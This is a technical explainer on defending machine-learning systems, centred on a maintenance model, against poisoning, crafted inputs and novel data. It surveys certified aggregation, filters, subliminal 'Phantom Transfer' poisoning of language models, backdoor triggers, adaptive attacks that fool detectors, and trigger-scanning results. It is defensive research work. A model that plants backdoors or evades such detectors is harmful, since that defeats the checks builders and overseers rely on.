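Partition voting limits the damage from poisoned records without identifying them. In Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a fixed rule assigns each training record to one of k separate groups, based only on the record's own content. The builder trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every prediction.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a pump is failing. Each added record goes to one group, so it can change at most one model's vote. Nine poisoned records can turn at most nine votes, which leaves the result at 26 to 24. A tenth could produce a tie. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the number of added or deleted records that cannot change the result is

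(v₁ − v₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down

The 1 allows for a tie that is decided against the winner. Altering a record counts as two changes because the altered version may move to another group, so the guarantee for a 35-to-15 vote covers only four altered records. The guarantee applies to any kind of poison, but it does not show whether the original majority was right.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column shows how many training images could be added or deleted with at least half the test images provably still classified correctly.

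| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

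Using more models can increase the guarantee on easy tasks, such as recognizing digits. On harder tasks, the models become so inaccurate that they rarely agree, and the guarantee shrinks. For comparison, Tran and colleagues' ordinary network, which had a different design, classified about 93% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Splitting the data among many models can be impractical when the dataset is small and failures are rare. If the builder of the maintenance model split its 20,000 records among 50 models, each would get about 400 records and four failures. At most 20 of the models could get one of the 20 gearbox failures, so at least 30 would train without an example. The vote would probably miss gearbox failures even if nobody had poisoned the data.

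Levine and Feizi's second method suits a plant that trusts its sensor readings but not its labels, because it protects only against changed labels. All the models learn features from the whole dataset without labels, and each then learns to classify using only the labels in its own group. With 250 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.3%, and predictions for half the test images would stay correct even if 124 labels were changed.

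Computing time is a smaller problem. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 of them on 1.28 million small images took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. Prediction took about eight times as long, which matters little when predictions are infrequent.

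Later versions change how the builder divides the data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several models to get stronger guarantees. Wang and Feizi describe a version that divides records by collection time. Its guarantee covers attacks that began late or lasted only briefly, so it would not cover a contractor who had falsified entries for years.

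### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also limits how much a single record can affect the model, although its main purpose is to stop the model from revealing individual records. Training caps how far each example can move the parameters and adds random noise. At a privacy level ε, changing k records can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). If ε is 0.1, nine poisoned records could raise a 1% chance of a harmful result to at most about 2.5%. With 50 poisoned records, the factor is about 148, which is too large to put any limit on that chance.

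Protection against 50 records would require a much smaller ε, such as 0.02, and therefore more noise. The standard method for releasing one average of n values between 0 and 1 adds noise with a typical size of 1/(nε). With ε = 0.02, that is 0.0025 for an average over 20,000 records but 0.25 for an average over 200 failures. Training a model involves many such quantities, so the loss of accuracy can be severe for small datasets and is likely to be greatest on rare cases.

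### Filtering data for language models

Filters can work very well on fine-tuning data when the poison produces an obvious change in the output. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored each example by the change it would make to the last layer of a language model. That change was concentrated in a few directions for most clean examples and spread more evenly for poisoned ones. The researchers think this is because a poisoned example has to teach an unrelated behaviour as well as the task.

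Tests of the filter used Llama-2-7B with four sets of questions and four kinds of trigger, and 10% of the data was poisoned. Without a defence, the attack success rate was between 50% and 99.5%. The filter caught every poisoned example and reduced the rate to 0% in all 16 combinations. On one set of questions, the reported scores imply that it also removed seven to nine clean examples for every ten poisoned ones, but accuracy on ordinary questions never fell by more than 1.7 percentage points.

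All the poisoned answers in that test invited the user to click on a malicious link, so even a search for repeated phrases might have found them. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied much less conspicuous poison. They used plausible exchanges about mathematics and programming, designed to make the model reveal other users' contributions. These normally made up about 2% of the data. The best filter missed most of the poison. It scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poison.

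Cleaning the fine-tuning data also doesn't remove a backdoor already in the downloaded model. In Li and colleagues' experiments on the security of fine-tuning, defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on filters. Its poisoned data consists of short, ordinary answers to everyday instructions. None of the answers openly praises the attacker's chosen subject, but a model trained on them comes to favour it. The four main subjects were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom.

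The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on answers from Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, and the preference appeared in nearly every combination. Tests on Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B gave success rates between 6% and 96%. Phantom Transfer therefore shows that a builder can't count on being safe by training a different model from the one that wrote the data. The original work on subliminal learning had offered that hope, because it found that traits did not pass reliably between different kinds of model.

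Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, including a control that deleted a random tenth of it. Some defences had far more information than a real builder would. One used a language model that received a full description of the attack and its subject before judging each answer, and another used a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's subject as its favourite after some of these defences. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

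| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word-frequency filter, using a clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewriting of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

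The word-frequency filters and language-model judges never caught more than 6% of the poison, about the same as the share of clean data they wrongly flagged. This is probably because no single answer contains anything wrong. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the preference lies in faint patterns of wording and framing across thousands of answers, which different models associate with the same subject. A filter that judges answers one by one has almost nothing to find. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, poison took effect only after it was combined with clean data, which is another reason not to judge data in isolation.

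Rewriting helped more than the researchers' phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. It cut the rate by at least half for three of the four subjects on GPT-4.1 Mini, although it reduced the rate less on GPT-4.1. Each rate comes from only 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

The test setup makes the failure of spectral signatures and similar methods less surprising. In the main experiments, every answer in the dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The researchers also took the features from a general text encoder, while Tran and colleagues had used a network trained on the poisoned data. The result is most relevant to builders who buy a whole dataset or have another model write one, and less relevant to those worried about a few bad contributors.

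The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, unlike in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, and both mixes are 40% poisoned. Adding trusted data should therefore weaken this attack, and a contributor who controls 1% of a dataset would probably achieve little with it. Open-ended instructions, such as requests for a story, transferred the preference much better than questions with one right answer, so a model that only sorts technicians' notes into categories is probably a poor target.

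The same kinds of filter worked on more conventional poison. Both the word-frequency filter and the language-model judge caught every example with an odd trigger word. A judge given a description of each attack also found every example in two datasets that use innocent-looking facts to change a model's behaviour, and all 1,035 answers in each of two datasets with hidden codes. Builders normally don't have such a description.

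Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many turns, barely distinguished the poisoned models from clean ones. Asking directly about favourite things raised suspicion in every test of a poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The audits did worse on models whose preference for Catholicism appeared only when a prompt mentioned Reagan, presumably because an auditor had no reason to mention him.

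## Can the system check an input before it acts?

The operator can add input validation, which checks each live input before the system acts on the model's prediction. This is needed even if the training data has been filtered, because filtering doesn't control what the model receives in use. Simple rules catch many faults with little computation. Statistical tests for unusual inputs are less reliable, and even when they work well, most of their alarms can be false.

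### Seven checks for the maintenance model

The checks work best in an order that lets each one rely on those before it:

1. Approved source: the reading comes from a registered sensor that signs its messages.
2. Format: the message has every expected field, a recent time and numbers where numbers belong.
3. Units: the message states its units, and the program converts them if necessary.
4. Physical range: the value is possible for this machine. A running pump's bearing is not at 900 °C.
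5. Rate of change: the value could have moved this far since the last reading.
6. Agreement between sensors: the readings are consistent with one another.
7. Statistical novelty: the combination of readings resembles the training data.

The units check fails if a technician fits a sensor that reports in inches but leaves the label at millimetres, and the readings may still pass the range check. Comparing the new readings with the old sensor's would help, since the average would drop by a factor of about 25 on the day of the replacement.

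Physics limits how fast some readings can change. A 20 kg steel bearing housing needs about 10 kilojoules to warm by one degree, so a rise of 40 degrees in one second would take about 400 kilowatts. Friction in a small pump can't supply that, so if a sensor reports such a rise, the sensor or its cable is probably faulty. But vibration can jump the moment a part breaks, so a strict limit on its rate of change would reject the readings that matter most. When a reading fails a check, the system should therefore block the automatic prediction and alert someone, but keep the reading.

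The system can check readings from different sensors against one another. A pump that moves 50 cubic metres of water an hour against a pressure of 4 bar delivers about 5.6 kilowatts to the water. If the motor's meter shows 4 kilowatts, at least one of the three readings is wrong, though the check doesn't identify which. With three sensors for the same quantity, the system can use the middle value, which a single faulty sensor cannot push outside the range of the other two. An attacker would have to alter several signals consistently, which is much easier if the signals all pass through one controller.

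### Where lists of permitted inputs work

A narrow operating domain makes it practical to list what the system will accept. Suppose a plant has four types of pump, each with three permitted speeds. The list has 12 entries, and the program rejects a new compressor even if its vibration resembles a pump's. A list of forbidden inputs would protect less, because somebody would have to think of the compressor beforehand. The permitted list still depends on honest and careful records, since it won't catch a compressor that a technician has registered as a pump.

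Such a list can't work for the content of pictures. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and every combination of them is a valid image. The program can check the camera, the file size and the brightness, but these don't determine what the picture shows. Free text has the same problem. Even a 200-character note has room for a prompt injection, and an attacker can reword any phrase the operator bans.

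Sometimes the builder can avoid giving the model free text. Technicians could choose the component, symptom and severity from menus, and the system could keep their written remarks for human readers only. The model would then lose whatever detail the menus leave out.

### Three novelty scores

Readings can satisfy every rule and still form a combination that was not in the training data. A novelty score measures how unusual an input is, and the system abstains when the score exceeds a threshold.

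The simplest score is the highest class probability:

confidence(x) = the largest p(class | x)

A low value suggests an unusual input. But classifiers are often confident on strange inputs, so this score misses many of them.

The energy score uses the class scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the formula, where f_c(x) is the score for class c and T is a constant, usually 1:

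E(x) = −T × log(sum over classes of e^(f_c(x)/T))

Higher energy suggests a more unusual input. Class scores of 2 and 0 give the same confidence as scores of −98 and −100, but the energies are −2.1 and 97.9, so energy distinguishes the two inputs. Energy fails as a check when an unusual input inflates the class scores. For example, scores of 20 and 0 give an energy of −20, which suggests a more familiar input than −2.1 does.

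The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features h lie from the nearest class of training examples:

D²(x) = the smallest, over classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. Suppose motor load and temperature, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, have a correlation of 0.9. A reading with both at +2 has D² = 4.2. A reading with load at +2 and temperature at −2 has D² = 80, although each value is still only 2 standard deviations from its average. A heavily loaded motor that stays cold is suspicious, but a range check on a single sensor would not detect it.

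The matrix is hard to estimate when there are many features, as *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) notes. With 100 features it contains 5,050 distinct numbers, far too many to estimate well from 200 failures. Changes in operating conditions also cause problems. To handle them, one baseline in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026), a contest in detecting machine faults from sound, calculates separate distances for the original and changed conditions and uses the smaller.

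### How well the scores work

The choice of score can make a very large difference with factory data. In *MouldIt*, Ayad (2026) simulated an injection-moulding machine, which makes plastic parts, and withheld one type of fault at a time from training. Each method's threshold allowed about 5% false alarms. The table shows the share of unfamiliar faults each method caught with the largest dataset, about 16,000 cycles.

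| Method | Pressure sensor only | Four sensor channels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, highest class probability | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Random forest, highest class probability | 30.1% | 72.2% |
| Distance to the five nearest training cycles | 64.1% | 79.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance with reconstruction error | 73.5% | 97.8% |
| Neural network designed for the task | 80.6% | 100% |

Reconstruction error measures how much a signal rebuilt from a compressed description differs from the original. With only the pressure sensor, logistic regression tended to be more confident about unfamiliar faults than about familiar cases, so its confidence score was worse than chance at telling them apart.

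A builder can also keep an existing classifier and add a separate novelty check. With four channels, a random forest combined with the Mahalanobis method rejected 1.9% of good parts and passed 2.2% of parts with unfamiliar faults. These results are probably optimistic because Ayad generated every cycle from one real recording and wrote the faults as formulas, and three of the fault types appeared only in the added channels.

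Results on photographs are less encouraging. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collected novel images from ImageNet's validation set. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of a detector and a conventionally trained classifier also accepted most of the novel ones. Mahalanobis-type scores did best on six of the eight models, by a small margin.

*MOOD* (2026) tested ways to detect unusual inputs to models that predict the properties of materials. It compared detectors across 264 settings by AUC, which here is the chance that a detector scores a random unusual input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Every detector that had not trained on unusual examples had a median AUC within 0.01 of that, and the best of them averaged 0.531.

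The best detector depends on how the model was trained, so the winner of a benchmark may not be the best choice for a builder's own model. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one image network. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in detection performance (AUC), more than the model or the detector did alone. More accurate models did not reliably give better detection, and some training methods that raised accuracy made detection worse. For heavily customised models, the researchers recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, because their performance varied less between models.

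Their figures also show a weakness of the highest class probability, since much of what it detects is ordinary difficulty in classifying an image. Its AUC was about 0.91 when they compared unusual images with familiar ones that the model had classified correctly, but only 0.68 when they compared them with familiar ones it had misclassified.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used measurements of a trained model's features to predict a shortlist of good detectors, without any unusual examples. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the performance gap between always using the single strongest detector and making the best possible choice. A builder who has to pick one detector from the shortlist may gain less.

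*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that a detector tuned on unusual examples may learn to recognise the particular dataset they came from. It will then pass a test on more examples from that dataset but fail on anything else. A plant that tunes its detector on recordings from one faulty sensor should test it on a different fault.

### The wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores can't solve the basic problem, which is that the scores don't measure whether an input came from outside the training distribution. The highest class probability measures whether the model is uncertain about which known label to choose, and a feature distance measures whether the input produces unusual features. Training a model to separate cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish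 either from an aeroplane.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. They also tested confidence-based scores on 14 ImageNet models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, those thresholds also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images.

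The problem also affects text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 92% of examples from each of two other datasets. One of them, SNLI, has the same task but different material, so accepting its examples may be harmless.

Li and colleagues tested whether a better score could have helped by training a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with examples of both, the classifier could not separate them completely. Any detector that uses the same features must make some of the same errors.

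The same criticism applies to modelling the training data directly. Suppose normal readings average 0 and a faulty sensor's readings average 2, with the same spread. The best rule flags only high readings. A rule that flags whatever is improbable under normal conditions also flags low readings, which the faulty sensor hardly ever produces. Choosing the better rule requires knowing something about the fault.

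Later work qualifies the criticism more than it refutes it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) traced one worse-than-chance result, an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents, to a mistake in the benchmark. The "new" class was in the training data, so the detector correctly treated it as familiar. Retraining without that class raised the AUC to 0.911. But in 19 correctly built tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the new class still did far better than detectors trained without them, which supports the original argument.

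Adding an "anything else" class can partly solve this problem for narrow models. Li and colleagues found that it works when the class's training examples resemble the unusual inputs that later arrive. A plant can record many likely faults by deliberately unplugging a sensor, loosening its mount or changing its units. Training on those recordings should help with those faults, but it would not prepare the model for a new compressor.

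Another design choice is whether the system should detect a change in its inputs or cope with it. A model that recognises failing pumps despite background noise is more useful than one that gives no answer whenever a fan is running. Li and colleagues found that training an image classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10%.

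### Why detectors of adversarial examples failed

An attacker can adjust an input until the detector accepts it. Vassilev and colleagues record that Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Such detectors often look good in their designers' tests because a standard attack tries only to change the model's answer and leaves traces that it has no reason to avoid. An adaptive attack includes the detector in its goal:

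minimise (loss for the answer the attacker wants) + c × (detector's novelty score)

The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The same gradient methods that fool the model can then fool the model and the detector at once.

The linear maintenance model with 100 features gives a failing pump a score of 0.5 and raises an alarm above 0. Suppose the system abstains when the score is between −0.2 and 0.2. If an attacker changes every feature by 0.051, just enough to silence the alarm, the score falls to −0.01 and the system abstains. A change of 0.08 per feature lowers the score to −0.3, which is outside the abstention range, so the system reports a healthy pump.

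A distance score may not help either. If the attack moves all the features to where those of healthy pumps normally lie, the Mahalanobis distance to the healthy class will be in the normal range. No detector that uses only those features could distinguish the altered input from a healthy pump's. Readings from a separate temperature sensor that the attacker can't reach could still reveal the difference.

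### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are truly unusual, and the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones:

| | Truly unusual | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are correct. A plant that makes one prediction an hour for each of 70 machines makes about 100,000 predictions in 60 days, so its staff would face about 83 false alarms a day.

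A false-alarm rate of 5% is a common setting. *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (2026) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores, so 5% of the training inputs exceed it. New ordinary inputs may exceed it more often, because the model was fitted to the training data. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms in the example to be right, assuming the system still caught the same share of unusual inputs.

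Waiting for repeated alarms before acting can reduce false alarms. The district-heating system in *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* keeps a counter that rises by one for each anomaly, falls by one for each normal reading and stays unchanged during maintenance work. If each normal reading had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 readings, while a lasting fault would trigger three in a row 86% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because harmless but unusual conditions such as a heatwave also last. The counter would also miss a single crafted input.

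### When should the system abstain?

Abstention means declining to use a prediction and passing the case to a person or a safe default. It is worthwhile when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs 50, a review costs 2 and p is the probability that the prediction is wrong, the system should ask for a review when

p × 50 > 2, or p > 4%

This assumes the reviewer is always right. If reviewers get 3% of cases wrong, the expected cost of a review is 2 + 0.03 × 50 = 3.5, and the threshold rises to 7%.

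Different mistakes usually have different costs. Suppose a missed failure costs 500, a needless inspection costs 5, and a review costs 2 and is always correct. A prediction of "healthy" is then worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.4%, while a prediction of "failing" is worth reviewing only above 40%. Ayad advises manufacturers to base the alarm threshold on what each kind of mistake costs them, and considers 5% false alarms high for production.

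The cost rule also shows whether a novelty detector is worth having. In the example, reviewing all 5,090 alarms would cost 10,180. If half of the 95 unusual inputs would have led to an error, and reviewers prevented every error, the saving at 50 per error would be about 2,400, which is less than the cost of the reviews. At 500 per error, the saving would be about 24,000, which is more than the reviews cost.

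The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p. A builder can correct the model's predicted probabilities by comparing them with actual outcomes on held-out data, but the correction holds only for inputs similar to that data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a builder wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled examples not used in training. For each example, the builder calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, then sorts these values and takes the 90th smallest. If that value is 0.7, every later prediction includes all labels with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the set contains only the first label, and the system can act. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both labels,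 and the system abstains.

The proof assumes that the new example and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new example's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old value. When it is no larger, the set contains the correct label. With n old examples and a permitted error rate α, the builder uses the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will often produce sets that contain every label.

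The guarantee is an average over all cases. If only 1% of machines are failing, a system that always answers "healthy" meets a 90% target even though it misses every failure. The builder can calibrate on failures separately, which takes at least 19 examples of failures for 95% coverage.

The larger difficulty is that the guarantee requires exchangeability, which fails when the plant buys a new compressor, conditions drift or an attacker chooses the input. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most unexpected inputs.

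The same ranking method can set the threshold for a novelty score. The threshold then controls the rate of false alarms on ordinary inputs but doesn't guarantee what share of unusual inputs it will catch. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) used such thresholds in a study of inspection robots. The Mahalanobis distance detected every unfamiliar case but tended to overfit the calibration data. Simplifying the covariance estimate made it more stable but less able to separate the cases it was meant to distinguish.

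### Safe defaults and limited powers

A check is useful only if a failed input leads to a sensible response. For a maintenance model, treating a missing prediction as "healthy" is a dangerous default. A better default is to return the machine to the fixed inspection schedule the plant used before it had a model. Stopping the machine could be worse if it is a pump that cools something else. NIST's outline proposes fail-safe procedures as a control but doesn't specify a default.

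The operator can also limit what a prediction may trigger. If the model can add inspections to the fixed schedule but can't cancel any, a missed failure leaves the plant no worse off than without the model, provided the staff don't relax because they trust it. A daily cap on automatic work orders would limit how much work a flood of false alarms could create. An emergency shutdown should run on separate equipment that a wrong prediction cannot disable. These limits work whether the cause is poisoning, a crafted input or a broken sensor, and nobody has to detect the cause. But they give up some of the model's savings, since the plant still pays for every scheduled inspection.

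### The limits of human reviewers

Many designs send doubtful cases to a person, but reviewers have limited time and attention. At five minutes each, 83 false alarms a day would take nearly seven hours. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time, so the daily work does little to reward care. An attacker who can submit inputs could also flood the review queue to hide a malicious one.

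Reviewers may not be able to see the problem. Some adversarial changes are too small to notice, and a résumé can contain text that is invisible on the page. Someone reviewing a maintenance alarm therefore needs evidence from outside the model, such as the raw signal, the machine's history or a reading from a handheld vibration meter. A reviewer who sees only the model's prediction and confidence has little basis for disagreeing.

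## How should a narrow model be tested and monitored?

Input checks and reviewers catch only some errors, so the builder also has to measure how often the whole system fails, before and after release. This is easier for a narrow model because the builder can list most of the conditions it will encounter.

### A test plan for the maintenance model

The test plan starts with the operating domain, defined precisely enough to test. For example, the model might cover four types of pump at three speeds, with one vibration sensor on the bearing nearest the motor, in a hall between 5 and 40 °C. Each limit suggests two tests, one to check that the model works just inside it and one to check that the system abstains just outside it. The builder should set the pass marks before running any tests, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a disappointing result afterwards.

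The test data should come from whole machines and sites that the model has never seen. A pump that breaks down leaves 168 hourly readings from its last week, all labelled as failures and many of them nearly identical. If the builder splits the records at random, these readings end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well just by recognising the pump. Zou and colleagues' fault model did far worse on withheld datasets than on a random split. A builder with records from five sites can train on four and test on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The worst result matters more than the average because the average can hide a site where the model is useless.

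The builder should also hold out data from a later period, for instance by training on records up to December and testing on those from January to June. This imitates real use, in which the model always makes predictions about a time after its training data ends.

Stress tests start by damaging one input at a time. A program can make each sensor go silent, freeze at its last value, read zero, report in the wrong units, lag by an hour or swap places with its neighbour. Applying these six faults to 20 sensors takes 120 tests. Testing every pair of sensors with every combination of faults adds 6,840 more, which a computer can easily run. For each test, the builder records whether the prediction was wrong and whether any check caught the fault.

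A builder can test a model without labels by making changes that should not affect its predictions. For example, predictions should stay the same if the readings start a minute later, a technician's note contains a spelling mistake or a résumé uses another font. The share of predictions that change measures how much the model relies on irrelevant details. A model that always answers "healthy" would pass these tests, so the builder also needs to test changes that should alter the answer, such as adding the vibration of a cracked bearing to a healthy signal.

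In the last tests, a person should try to beat the system. M3AAWG's *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), guidance from an industry group that fights messaging abuse, recommends such red-team tests and testing on systems as close as possible to the real one. The tester should know the filters and thresholds, since many published defences failed only against attacks designed to beat them. For the maintenance model, one tester could play the dishonest contractor and try to get 20 false repair records approved.

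### Poison trials

A poison trial tests whether the data checks work. The builder copies the training data into a separate environment, adds known poison, and runs the usual filtering, training and release tests. The environment must be separate because a poisoned record that leaked back into the real training data would be a genuine attack. Someone other than the person who runs the filters should choose the poison.

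Auditors already do something similar for privacy. They insert canaries, which are artificial and easily identified examples, into training data and then measure how much of them the model reveals (Vassilev et al., NIST, 2025).

The share of poison that a filter catches can be misleading, because the examples it misses may be enough for the attack to succeed. Suppose the trial adds 50 poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set of about 1,000. According to Souly and colleagues' formula, the attack would succeed 86% of the time without a filter. If a filter catches 60% of the poison, 20 examples remain and the attack would still succeed 61% of the time. If it catches 80%, 10 remain and the success rate falls to 19%. The trial should therefore train a model on the data that passes the filter and measure the attack success rate directly.

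Trials should vary the amount and kind of poison, including relabelled gearbox failures, a faint trigger in the vibration signal and false entries spread over many months. Some trials should contain no poison, to measure how many genuine records the filters discard. The builder can also measure how long staff take to trace the poison to the account that submitted it. A good result covers only the kinds of poison tested, so it is stronger evidence that the defences would stop a careless contractor than that they would stop an inventive one.

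### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

The builder can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of tests without failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. At 100,000 predictions every 60 days, a failure rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 errors.

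The limit holds only if the tests are independent. If the 3,000 readings come from ten pumps and the model tends to be right or wrong about a whole pump, there are effectively only about ten tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The limit also has to be calculated separately for each kind of case. If only 60 of the tests were gearbox failures, the model could still miss 5% of gearbox failures.

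The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If a trigger occurs by chance in one ordinary input in a million, the 3,000 tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it. A backdoored model can then pass every test and still fail whenever the attacker uses the trigger. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because even a small language model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has about 119 trillion possible three-token phrases.

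### Reconstructing a trigger

A scan looks for a backdoor in the finished model without waiting for the trigger to appear. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that would turn any image into a given class. For each class t, it chooses a mask m, which says how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern Δ to put there, so as to minimise

average loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ × (size of m)

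over a set of clean images x. In a clean model, a patch usually has to cover much of the picture before every image looks like a stop sign. If an attacker has taught the model that a small yellow square means "stop sign", a patch of about that size is enough.

The next step is to check for a class whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the patches for ten classes cover 12, 72, 76, 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90 and 94 pixels. The median is 83 and the median distance from it is 6, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.9. The 12-pixel patch is 8 standard deviations from the median, beyond the usual cut-off of 2. No other patch is more than 1.3 standard deviations away.

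This comparison cannot work for a maintenance model with only two classes, "failing" and "healthy". The median of two patch sizes is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and neither can stand out. The builder would instead have to compare the patches with those of clean models of the same design.

### The findings of TrojAI

The largest test of such scans was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It began in 2019, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), appeared in January 2026. In each round, research teams received sample models, some with backdoors, and submitted a detector that the organisers ran on hidden models. The table gives the AUC of detectors based on trigger reconstruction in some rounds (0.5 is chance). Each number comes from a different team.

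| Models scanned | Round | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.61, 0.90, 0.93 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | April 2021 | 0.79, 0.94 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network-security models | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00, 1.00 |

The perfect scores on language models depended on strong backdoors, since the organisers had included only models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, though, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

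Another approach is weight analysis, which means checking a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. Reese and colleagues found that it was fast and worked best on small models when the analyst had similar models to compare against, but got much worse on large ones. Weight analysis is therefore better suited to a small industrial model than to a large language model, provided the builder can train clean copies for comparison.

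Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A reconstructed trigger may therefore be a learned shortcut rather than something an attacker inserted. Finding a shortcut is still useful to a builder, because it can cause errors even if nobody exploits it. More seriously, the detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, and a method developed for images often failed on text. The AUCs therefore describe detectors tuned to each contest, and a builder should expect worse results on an unfamiliar model.

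### Scanning language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, describes one of several new scanners for language models published in 2026. The scanner uses the tendency of models to memorise their poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. It then collects strings that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger. A string is suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the output more predictable and the model's usual answer unlikely. Finally, the scanner adds the best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

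The scanner only needs to recover part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, one piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

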